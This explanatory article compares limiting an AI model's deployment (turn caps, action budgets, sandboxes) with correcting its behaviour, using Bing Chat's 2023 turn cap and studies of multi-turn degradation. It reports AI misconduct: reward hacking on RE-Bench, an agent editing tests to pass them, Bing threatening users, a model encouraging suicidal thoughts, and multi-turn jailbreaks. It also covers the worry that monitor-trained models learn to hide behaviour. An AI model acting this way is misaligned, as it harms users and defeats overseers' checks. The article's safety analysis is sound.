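# Limiting where and how long an AI model runs instead of correcting its behavior

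## What is the difference between restricting a model and correcting it?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes do things their developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may turn hostile, or a coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, may delete something it should have left alone. The developer can correct the model, usually through further training, so that it no longer tends to behave that way. Or the developer can leave the model unchanged and restrict the conditions in which it runs, by shortening conversations, allowing fewer actions, or giving it less text to work from or access to less of the computer. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft capped its Bing chatbot at five exchanges per conversation.

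Training sets a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do in a given situation. One example is reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a loophole without doing what the developer intended. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the research group METR in which OpenAI's o3 model exploited such loopholes in 30.4 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. That figure describes a disposition, so one would expect o3 to reward hack again on similar tasks with similar loopholes.

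The deployment envelope is the set of conditions under which a developer allows a model to run: how long it runs, how many actions it can take, and what context, tools and access it has. One model can run in many envelopes. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) point out in *AI-GRACE* that the same language model can serve as a read-only assistant or as an agent authorized to change a company's records, and that testing the model alone cannot show whether either use is justified.

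"Deployment envelope" is a descriptive phrase, not a settled technical term. Cuneo and colleagues use "Agent Operating Envelope" for a specification of permitted actions and the conditions for calling in a human. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an "Agent Operational Envelope" with five parts: the actions an agent may perform, the domains it may reason about, safety properties that must always hold, regulatory rules, and a level of autonomy. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) uses "delegation envelope" for the set of actions an agent may take without asking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for whatever the agent can reach.

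Tuan and Sanyal's five parts do not correspond exactly to restrictions on a model. One of their safety properties, for an agent that does compliance work at a financial firm, is that it never reveals a suspicious-activity report to the person the report concerns. The agent could break that rule using only the tools it has permission to use, so the rule describes the behavior an operator hopes for rather than a condition under which the agent runs. The five parts also leave out duration, which a cap on conversation length controls.

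### Four kinds of limit

Most limits on how a model runs fall under one of these headings:

- A turn cap is a maximum number of chat turns in a session or a day, a chat turn being one user message and the model's reply: after the fifth reply, the user has to start a new conversation.
- An action budget is a maximum number of tool calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), minutes or dollars that an agent may use on a task: a coding agent stops after 50 commands, finished or not.
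- A context limit shrinks the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far: a support chatbot receives only the last ten messages.
- A sandbox scope sets which files, programs and networks an agent can reach from inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment: the agent can edit one project folder and has no internet connection.

For coding agents, a "turn" is all the work done between two human inputs, which may include hundreds of actions. A limit of five turns, which is tight for a chatbot, therefore barely restricts an agent.

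Sandbox scopes usually follow the rule of least privilege, which gives a program or agent only the access its current task needs. Microsoft describes rebuilding its Azure SRE Agent, which helps run cloud systems, so that each grant of authority covers one task and expires when that task ends. A prohibited action then fails to execute. Developers can also add permission prompts, so that a human must approve an agent's next action before it runs. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats the agent's resulting degree of independence as a deliberate design decision, separate from its capability.

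A little arithmetic shows how a turn cap can lower risk without correcting anything. Let the hazard $h_t$ be the chance that misbehavior occurs at turn $t$, if it has not occurred before. The chance of at least one incident in a conversation of $n$ turns is then

$$P(n) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t).$$

Correcting a model lowers the hazard $h_t$, the chance that the conversation goes wrong at turn $t$, while a cap lowers only the number of turns, $n$. If the hazard is 1 percent at every turn, a 50-turn conversation goes wrong about 39 percent of the time and a 5-turn conversation about 5 percent of the time. Retraining that halved the hazard would lower the 50-turn figure only to 22 percent, so in this example the 5-turn cap reduces the risk per conversation more. But ten 5-turn conversations carry the same combined risk as one 50-turn conversation. If users start a new conversation whenever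 they reach the cap, it doesn't reduce the total risk unless the hazard rises during a conversation and drops back when a new one begins.

### Lifting the limit

There is a simple test for telling restriction from correction: lift the limit and see whether the behavior returns.

Suppose a coding agent makes failing software tests pass by editing the tests, and its developer stops this by making the test files read-only. To check whether the model itself has changed, the developer can restore write access, give the same model the same tasks, and count how often it edits the tests. If it does so as often as before, its disposition never changed, but if the rate stays low, something in the model is different. The comparison needs a count from before the limit and, where the behavior is dangerous, a setting where its return does no harm. It tests only whether the model changed, not whether the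 limit works, because a limit may work perfectly while it is in place and the behavior may still return once it is removed.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is harder to classify. It can look like a restriction because the model keeps the knowledge it declines to share. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), distinguishes it from removing the dangerous ability altogether, which the paper calls technically elusive so far. Refusal training is correction because the model would still decline if every cap, filter and sandbox were removed, though the correction may be fragile. Ng and colleagues cite findings that a short spell of extra training, called fine-tuning, on about ten harmless examples weakened safety training by more than 30 percent. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to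 get around refusals, can bring back the harmful behavior without retraining. Fine-tuning changes the model's disposition again, and a jailbreak puts the model in a situation where the trained refusal does not hold, so neither works by lifting a limit on how the model runs.

An output filter checks a model's answers and blocks the ones that break a rule. It restricts the model rather than correcting it, because the blocked text would come through if the filter were switched off. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, separates restriction from correction by putting the moderation rules in a configuration that the operator controls. The operator can revise the rules without retraining the model, or even replace the model. But a filter is at best a borderline case of limiting where and how long a model runs, since the model still runs for just as long, has the same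 tools, and writes the same text. A filter also stops being purely a restriction if the developer trains the model on its verdicts. Shah and colleagues are wary of doing this with monitoring systems, since the model could learn to hide the bad behavior instead of dropping it.

Shah and colleagues list release to selected customers only among their defenses against misuse. This does not correct the model, because opening it to everyone would make the misuse possible again. It also falls outside the deployment envelope, because it limits who uses the model, not how the model runs, and an approved customer may get unlimited turns and every tool. Selective release could be enough against malicious users. But if the model misbehaves with well-meaning users, it only reduces the number of people who run into the problem.

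*No More, No Less* (2026) proposes a limit that works inside the model. A monitor reads each request, a decision rule sets how much of the model's internal capability to grant, and a third component enforces that level without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training). This counts as a restriction because granting full capability restores everything the model could do.

### Stopgap, layer or substitute

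Whether a restriction is a good idea depends partly on what the developer wants it for. It can be a stopgap that limits the problem while the developer looks for a fix, a permanent layer alongside a fix in case the fix fails, or a substitute for a fix that nobody is working on.

Most of the safety literature describes using several layers of safeguards together. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers adopting "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Shah and colleagues plan two lines of defense against a model that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They first train the model to be aligned, then use monitoring and access control to reduce harm if the training did not work. For the second line, they treat the model as an untrusted insider. *Securing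 Computer-Use Agents* (2026) likewise makes least privilege and sandboxing part of a deployment's design, and objects to using them only for incident response.

Ng and colleagues come closest to defending limits as a substitute for correction. They argue that training aims at a statistical stand-in for what people want, and that a model can exploit the gap silently. A formal rule, such as human approval before any shell command, fails in ways they say engineers can see and often repair within hours. They also surveyed 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged which safeguard outside the model could have prevented or softened each one. This is useful evidence that outside limits might have helped, but it doesn't show that better training would have failed, because the survey did not cover that question. The paper is also inconsistent about how much it claims. The abstract locates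 safety in a checkable record of the agent's actions, "not the model", while the introduction has "not only the model". The introduction's version is an argument for combining limits with training, which few people would dispute, but the abstract's version is an argument for replacing training with limits and needs a good deal more support.

The same cap can be a stopgap, a layer or a substitute. For example, a developer might give the agent that edits its tests a budget of 50 commands. The budget is a stopgap if the developer is retraining the agent and plans to raise the budget afterwards, a layer if the developer retrains the agent but keeps the budget, and a substitute if the developer moves on to other work instead of retraining. The budget is 50 in every case, so an outsider cannot tell which it is without knowing what else the developer is doing. A stopgap becomes a substitute if work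 on the fix stops, even if no one decided that it should.

### Bostrom's boxes and Drexler's services

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the underlying distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site, capability control restricts what an AI can do, while motivation selection tries to shape what it wants to do. Bostrom's capability controls included boxing (minimizing contact with the outside world), stunting (limiting the system's abilities or information) and tripwires (shutting the system down if it crosses some boundary). His category is wider than limits on where and how long a model runs, because it also includes incentives, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest.

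Bostrom did not expect much of limits in the long run. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, sets out the difficulties. A boxed AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate. A stunted AI may be too weak to be useful or still strong enough to be dangerous, and a strong one might infer a great deal from very little information. In an interview with Popular Science, which Hot Air reprinted as *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), Bostrom said limits could help in the early stages of development, but he thought nobody could keep "a super-intelligent genie locked up in its bottle" even for a short time, partly because it might trick its human gatekeepers. On this view, the lasting solution has to come from the system's values.

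K. Eric Drexler was more hopeful about limits because he started from a different kind of system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services that "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. His example is translation, which ends once the system has produced the translated text. Deep knowledge of history or chemistry would improve the translation without giving the system any reason to plan beyond that task.

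Drexler's argument for limits does not require anyone to understand a model's inner workings. A system cannot perform a task that depends on information it lacks, and it cannot pass that information to another system, even if their communications are hard to interpret. Developers can have a system perform a task without accumulating memory across tasks. Competition to deliver results quickly and cheaply also reduces the computation spent on anything else. He held that these points apply at any level of intelligence, which is his sharpest disagreement with Bostrom.

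He still thought his proposal would mitigate the problem of controlling general agents but not solve it. He saw no sharp boundary between safe services and unsafe agents. People could use the services to build dangerous agents, and he thought someone probably would unless others actively prevented it. Services working together might also develop agent-like behavior that nobody had designed. He doubted that the classic boxing situation would ever arise, because AI capability would be spread over many systems and most of it would always be outside any given box.

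Unlike a turn cap, Drexler's bounds also shape the system during development, because he wanted developers to optimize each system for its bounded task. A translation system built this way would have nothing else to do with an extra hour, so there may be no bad behavior to return when the limit is lifted. A general-purpose language model, however, is trained on a vast range of tasks, and an operator who deploys it as a read-only assistant can later give it authority over the company's records. If a model is given bounded tasks without bounded training, Bostrom's worry about what happens once the limits come off still applies.

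## Why did Microsoft cap Bing Chat at five turns, and what became of the cap?

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that could search the web, summarize the results and answer follow-up questions. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released to the public. Microsoft gradually admitted people from a waiting list, according to *The new Bing* (2023), its account of its safety measures.

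Within days, testers were publishing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or infatuated. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote in *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it* (The Irish Times, 2023) that the chatbot told him, out of nowhere, that it loved him, and then tried to convince him to leave his wife. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'*, it called another reporter, Matt O'Brien, ugly and short and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the chatbot's threat to a user who had tweeted about extracting its hidden instructions: "I can even expose your personal information and reputation to the public."

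Some of these conversations began with ordinary requests. In one exchange, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, a user asked for showtimes for the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot insisted that it was still 2022 and that the film had not come out. When the user disagreed, it replied, "You have not been a good user."

Microsoft had quietly tested the chatbot in India and possibly other countries, and on November 23, 2022, a user posted a very similar conversation in a public support thread. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, guessed that nobody on the relevant teams had seen this warning. Microsoft later wrote that its internal testing would not typically turn up such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it ran a public preview to find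 unusual uses.

### Two explanations and a cap

Microsoft first addressed the problem in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, a blog post that SupplyChainBrain, a trade publication, dates to February 15. Microsoft wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It explained that a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. Microsoft thought most people would never see this because it took a lot of prompting, though a few testers had chatted for two hours. It suggested adding a tool for starting over and finer control over tone. The post did not mention a cap, but Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the New York Times that the company was considering one.

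Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, gave a more specific account in a message that Willison quotes. He said that when a user writes rude or strange things for several turns, the model mixes up who said what and starts predicting the user's next message instead of replying. This is plausible because a language model works by continuing a text, and the text of a chat contains both sides. A model that mixes up the speakers can therefore carry on in the angry user's voice.

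Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per session and 50 per day on Friday, February 17, a date that Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023) confirms. After the fifth turn, users had to clear the context by clicking a broom icon before they could continue. Microsoft's stated reason, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, was that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model".

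Microsoft added that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each side's contribution counts as a message, 50 messages are 25 turns, well beyond the 15 questions at which Microsoft had noticed trouble, so the second figure could leave out many conversations that were at risk. The company gave no figure for conversations of more than five turns, which the cap would interrupt, or of more than 15, which were at risk by its own account.

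Both of Microsoft's explanations imply that the risk rises during a conversation and drops when a new one starts, because confusing material and hostile remarks build up in the context until the user clears it. The cap could therefore help even if users started again. On either explanation, the five-turn limit and the broom button mattered much more than the daily limit, which still allowed ten new conversations a day. But neither obviously explains the *Avatar* argument, which began with a factual error about the date.

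### From five turns to thirty

The cap drew a backlash on social media, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) said the cap had made the chatbot useless for technical work such as coding. On February 21, four days after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) confirms the date. In its announcement, Microsoft attributed the original cap to "a handful of cases" and said that many users wanted longer chats back. It promised to restore them "responsibly" but did not mention any fix that had made a sixth turn safe, though one extra turn probably added little risk.

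Microsoft's executives announced most of the later increases on Twitter.

| Date (2023) | Turns per session | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long chats confuse the model |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer chats |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Already promised on February 21 |
| Before March 6 | 8 | 100 | A new prompt, named in advance as a prerequisite |
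| By March 7 | 8 | 120 | "Seems to be holding up fine" |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | "Steady progress with quality of experience" |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | None |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 | A weekend test "to see how things go" |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | None |

The February 24 and March 7 entries come from Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023). Neowin also reported the March 8 and March 13 increases, and Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) reported the last one.

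The eight-turn limit must have been in place before March 6, because on March 7 Parakhin apologized for an accidental drop from eight to six the day before. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* reported the limit without a clear date. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) dates the 20-turn limit to March 25, a Saturday. This fits the announcement by Michael Schechter, a Bing vice president, of a test "this weekend", quoted in gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. Tech Newsday's report of March 31 came after Schechter had said the test went well. Pureinfotech is unreliable on other details. An update line dated March 27 gives the limits as six turns per session and 60 per day, which were a month out of date, and the article describes the original daily limit as 50 sessions when Microsoft had set it at 50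 turns.

### How the limit disappeared from Copilot

By September 2023, some users wanted 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers. Parakhin answered that "nobody hits 30", according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changed, and did not mention hostile replies.

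Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot in November 2023 and then removed the limits in stages. It first lifted the daily limit for free users, in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024), though Schechter said the company would still watch for automated scraping. On April 2, 2024, Microsoft removed both the daily and the per-conversation limits for business customers with a Copilot for Microsoft 365 license. It announced this together with priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, and said the changes would bring "faster, more comprehensive responses".

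Consumers still had a turn cap that day. In *Message Count Question* (2024), a post on Microsoft's support forum, an anonymous Chrome user asked why the limit had jumped overnight from five messages to 30. The user thought five was normal for Chrome. If that is right, some people still had the original five-turn cap more than a year after Microsoft began relaxing it. It is very unlikely that they had it because the model got confused sooner in Chrome.

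The best evidence for when the consumer cap ended is another user's post. On October 26, 2024, Chobitsu (2024) wrote in *Copilot* that a recent update had removed the limit on messages per conversation. That puts the removal between April and October 2024, probably toward the end of that period. Chobitsu estimated that one conversation had reached about 10,000 messages, and reported strange fragments that looked like other people's chats, followed by an error that blocked further messages. One user's account cannot establish what went wrong, but it shows how far the allowed conversation length had grown from five turns.

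Microsoft's current description of Copilot's safeguards for individual users, dated November 10, does not list a turn cap (Microsoft, 2026). It says Copilot may remind people to take a break after a long continuous conversation. Copilot still has usage caps, which vary by feature and subscription plan (Microsoft, 2026). In *New CO-Pilot behavior starting today*, forum member FrancoDT (2026) described reaching a strict daily limit for free users in August 2026 and seeing a suggestion to upgrade. Such a limit restricts how much people use Copilot, but does not stop a single conversation from going wrong.

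### Did Microsoft correct the model before raising the cap?

Microsoft changed several other things while the cap was low. According to Willison, it added filters around February 17 that cut off conversations when users encouraged Bing to discuss its opinions or feelings. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) dates these restrictions slightly later, alongside the increase to six turns. By February 24 Microsoft had introduced a tagging system, which labeled parts of the context so the model could tell the user's words from its own replies and from search results. On February 28 it began rolling out new hidden instructions, "Prompt v96", which changed the chatbot's tone. At about the same time, Microsoft let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" answers, added a turn counter, and said it had improved behaviors that made replies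 "appear defensive or adversarial".

Parakhin had said that Prompt v96 required the tagging system, and that raising the turn limit required v96. The limit seems to have risen from six turns to eight within days after the new prompt. This is the best evidence that Microsoft fixed something before it allowed noticeably longer conversations. If Parakhin was right about the cause, the tags addressed it directly, because a model that can tell the speakers apart is less likely to continue the wrong speaker's lines.

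That still isn't evidence that Microsoft corrected the model's disposition. Tags and prompts change the text a model receives, and a developer can add both without further training. The same model might have behaved just as badly if Microsoft had gone back to the old format. In its February 21 post, the company referred to "improvements in the model", but it did not say whether it had retrained anything and published no before-and-after measurements of hostile replies.

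Microsoft's later safety documents suggest that the problem remained unsolved. In April 2023, when the cap was 20 turns, Microsoft's *The new Bing* listed the turn limit as its measure against "conversational drift" and added that the company was still evaluating other approaches. Microsoft (2024) repeated the passage almost word for word the following February, when the cap was 30. This is hard to reconcile with Parakhin's remark that the limit mainly slowed down bots. His account seems more believable, because a 30-turn cap allows conversations twice as long as those in which Microsoft first noticed trouble, and Microsoft may simply have carried the passage over from the earlier edition.

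The cap's clearest advantage was that Microsoft could impose it quickly, without having to understand the model any better. It did so ten days after launch and two days after first describing the problem in public. The cap probably also reduced the outbursts. From late February, the technology press mostly reported higher limits rather than new threats and declarations of love. But Microsoft added filters on talk about feelings at almost the same time, and these would have stopped much of Roose's conversation on their own. Reporters may also have lost interest, and testers may have tired of provoking the chatbot. Microsoft could have separated these effects by leaving a random group of testers uncapped, with the same filters and prompts as everyone else, but it reported no such comparison.

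Raising the cap was a rough test of whether the behavior would return. No session could reach 15 turns until March 13, so the lack of trouble before then isn't evidence of how the chatbot would behave in the long conversations that had caused problems. Microsoft was then satisfied enough to double the limit from 15 to 30 turns by June. This is some evidence that the chatbot as a whole, with its tags, filters and new prompt, had become better behaved in conversations of that length. It doesn't show that the underlying model had changed, because Microsoft never released the February setup again without the cap.

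## Do models behave worse as conversations and tasks get longer?

Microsoft capped the length of Bing Chat conversations because it believed that the chatbot behaved worse as a conversation went on and that starting a new one fixed the problem. Whether a cap reduces risk depends on whether that belief is true.

If the hazard (the chance of misbehavior at a given turn) is the same number $p$ throughout, the chance of at least one incident in $n$ turns is

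$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If the risk per turn, $p$, is 0.1 percent, 50 turns carry a total risk of 4.9 percent, whether they come in one session or in ten sessions of 5. A cap on session length therefore does not reduce this risk if users restart and continue for the same total number of turns.

Now suppose the hazard grows with the turn number, so that it is $a$ at the first turn, $2a$ at the second and $ak$ at turn $k$, and drops back to $a$ in each new session. A session of $m$ turns then has $a(1+2+\dots+m) = am(m+1)/2$ expected incidents. If a user takes $N$ turns in sessions of $m$ turns each, the expected total is

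$$\frac{N}{m}\cdot\frac{am(m+1)}{2}=\frac{aN(m+1)}{2}.$$

If $a$ is 0.02 percent and $N$ is 50, that comes to 0.255 incidents for one long session and 0.03 for ten short ones. The cap prevents 88 percent of the incidents, even though people use the chatbot just as much.

The hazard could also jump once and then stay level, or fall as the session goes on. The table gives the expected number of incidents in 50 turns for an example of each.

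| How the hazard changes within a session | One session of 50 turns | Ten sessions of 5 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Constant: 0.1% at every turn | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rising: 0.02% at the first turn, 0.04% at the second, and so on | 0.255 | 0.03 |
| One jump: 0.1% at the first turn, 0.5% at every later turn | 0.246 | 0.21 |
| Falling: a session ten times as long has only four times the risk | 0.10 | 0.25 |

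If the risk of bad behavior jumps only once, after the first turn, a five-turn cap on conversations barely helps, because four of every five turns still come after the jump. If the risk falls as the conversation continues, the cap does harm, because each restart takes the user back to the first turn, where the risk is highest.

All of this assumes that starting a new session returns the risk of bad behavior to its initial level. It may not if the user pastes in the old conversation, the chatbot remembers earlier chats, or the bad behavior comes from what the user keeps asking for.

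The same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes, which researchers have measured much more often than misbehavior. A model can make more mistakes as a conversation gets longer without misbehaving more. For example, losing track of a spreadsheet after 20 turns doesn't make it more likely to threaten the user.

### Models lose competence at the second turn

The best-known study of long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), concerns competence. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. In one arithmetic problem, the user asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers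 later. Other tasks included writing Python code, querying databases and summarizing documents. The researchers ran every instruction ten times on each of 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named the work one of its outstanding papers.

On average, models scored 39 percent lower when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it whole. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss. Models did worse in the split conversations despite having an advantage there, since they could try again after a wrong answer as long as the user had more pieces to reveal.

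Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best runs (the 90th percentile) were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, guess at missing details, and keep their wrong answers after getting the real details.

The result most relevant to a turn cap comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did worse even when an instruction was split into only two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. A five-turn cap comes too late to prevent this drop, which is the only large one in the table.

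Clearing the conversation does help. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the user ended a split conversation by restating every piece in one message, and 90.9 when it received the same list at the start of a fresh conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier exchange must have lowered its score. A restart therefore helps if the user restates the whole request, and a cap at least forces the restart. But a user who starts over and again supplies the details one at a time will probably get the same poor result.

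Later studies of competence mostly find an early drop too. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the method to systems that look up documents before answering, using ten models and 1.5 million simulated conversations. Answer quality fell by 11.7 percent on average when the system searched with everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3 percent when it searched with only the latest message. The questions required two to four steps of reasoning, and those with more steps made for longer conversations. In the first setup, the loss was largest on two-step questions, at 6.2 points, compared with 2.1 on three-step questions and 2.4 on four-step questions. If length itself caused the loss, it should have been largest on the four-step questions. Scores on the harder questions were low to begin with, which left less room to fall, but the two-step questions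 also had the largest loss in percentage terms.

In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) gave nine models an opening request and two follow-ups, all of which required software tools. Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request. Most of the drop came at the first follow-up, and scores were roughly flat after that. But the follow-ups were new requests, and the researchers did not test them on their own, so some may have been harder than the opening request.

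*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, has the same weakness but follows conversations for longer. In its tests, GPT-4o and Gemini did much worse after the first question and then leveled off, while a Llama model got worse at every turn. The benchmark has 238 conversations for the first three turns but only 40 for the sixth, so there is much less data on the later decline than on the initial drop. By contrast, in *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026), which used yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi-4 became more accurate as conversations went on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 became slightly less accurate when the conversation contained misleading material, and less willing to say it didn't know.

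### Persona drift depends on the subject

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study of "persona drift", is a closer match for Bing's outbursts, which were a problem of character rather than competence. In the study, three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) played 275 characters, such as a jester, a consultant and a ghost. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal assistant persona. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, and a model's position along it indicates how much it is acting like its usual self.

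The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed within their normal range when helping with coding and writing. They drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations, where the user was working through emotional problems, and in philosophical conversations about AI and self-awareness. The pattern held for all three tested models and for each of the three AI systems that played the users. None of the simulated users was trying to break the model's safety training.

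A turn cap that applies to every subject interrupts many coding sessions to limit drift, which happens mainly in other kinds of conversation. Models are more likely to drift in a conversation like Kevin Roose's two-hour talk with Bing about its feelings than in a request for *Avatar* showtimes.

Lu and colleagues also tested what moves a model along this direction. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written rather than on its previous position. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away from its usual persona, while requests for checklists or edits kept it in that persona. This weakens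 the case for restarting, because a user who opens a new chat with the same kind of message may get much the same reply. But people usually write such messages only after a conversation has gone on for a while, so a cap on conversation length could still prevent some of them.

A model can drift from its usual persona without misbehaving, for example by playing a poet. To test whether drift is linked to harm, the researchers asked a model to play a character in the first turn and then made a harmful request in the second. The further the model was from its usual persona, the more often it complied, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The choice of character also mattered, since the model complied more as a demon than as an angel, though both were about equally far from the assistant persona. Because the experiment produced drift by instruction in a two-turn conversation, it doesn't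 show how often drift leads to harm in a long one. The paper does describe individual cases, including one in which Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

### What OpenAI said about long conversations

The most direct statement that length weakens safety training comes from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), which followed reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, said that safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

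OpenAI's statement describes misbehavior that becomes more likely as conversations get longer. It deserves considerable weight, because OpenAI can see far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little to gain from admitting the problem. But the company did not say how often such failures happened or after how many messages they became more likely. Without those figures, nobody can work out where to set a cap, or whether five turns would be any better than fifty.

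OpenAI also said it was researching how to keep ChatGPT's behavior reliable across conversations, so that it would still respond safely when a user who had mentioned suicide in one chat started another. This is a serious objection to relying on restarts, because clearing the context removes the model's only sign that the user is in danger along with whatever was wearing down the safety training.

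Outside researchers have since counted unsafe replies turn by turn. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models with simulated attackers who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The models almost always replied safely at first, but the share of safe replies fell as the conversations continued, to as little as 15 percent. Unsafe replies therefore seem to become more likely as a conversation gets longer, at least when someone keeps trying to elicit them.

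*TAF-MED* (2026) reports enough detail to calculate the hazard directly. In 4,000 three-turn conversations, users said they intended to treat themselves and asked for medical guidance. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4 percent of first replies, 63.0 percent of second replies and 53.1 percent of third replies. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,565 turned unsafe at the second turn, a hazard of 54 percent. Of the remaining 1,350, 224 turned unsafe at the third turn, a hazard of 17 percent.

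The hazard jumped and then fell. The fall does not mean that the models became more careful, because the conversations still safe after the second turn were disproportionately those with weaker follow-up questions or more resistant models. Some follow-ups were much more effective than others. Asking for educational purposes produced unsafe guidance 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent for asking about getting hold of a drug. A five-turn cap would not have interrupted any of these conversations.

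### More turns also mean more attempts

Studies of deliberate attacks often count the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once. That share rises with the number of turns even if the model is as safe at turn ten as at turn one. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), published in November by the technology company Cisco, used this kind of count to compare attacks on eight open-weight models. Attacks over several turns succeeded 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent for single-turn attacks, according to Desmarais in the Euronews article *Most safety precautions for AI tools can be bypassed*. Desmarais wrote that AI "will forget its safety measures" the longer someone talks to it.

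A constant chance of success per exchange is enough to explain the reported 64 percent, so that figure does not establish any forgetting. Each conversation had between five and ten exchanges. If every exchange were an independent attempt with a 13 percent chance of success, at least one attempt would succeed in 50 percent of five-exchange conversations and 75 percent of ten-exchange conversations. Attempts on the same model are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. Length may therefore still have some effect, but this comparison can't measure its size.

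*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the same two attack success rates for 15 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. For Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 2.19 percent on one turn to 11.16 percent over several, and for GPT-5.4 it rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. By the same arithmetic, about five independent attempts would account for the first increase and about ten for the second. But for Amazon's Nova Lite, the multi-turn rate was 34.74 percentage points lower than the single-turn rate. Extra attempts at the same request cannot lower an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, so the single-turn and multi-turn attacks must have differed in more than length.

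A cap on conversation length does more to prevent multi-turn attacks if they work because the model concedes a little at each turn, since the attacker loses that progress at every restart. If they work mainly because they allow more attempts, a determined attacker can make those attempts in separate conversations with only a few extra clicks.

### Do agents have a half-life?

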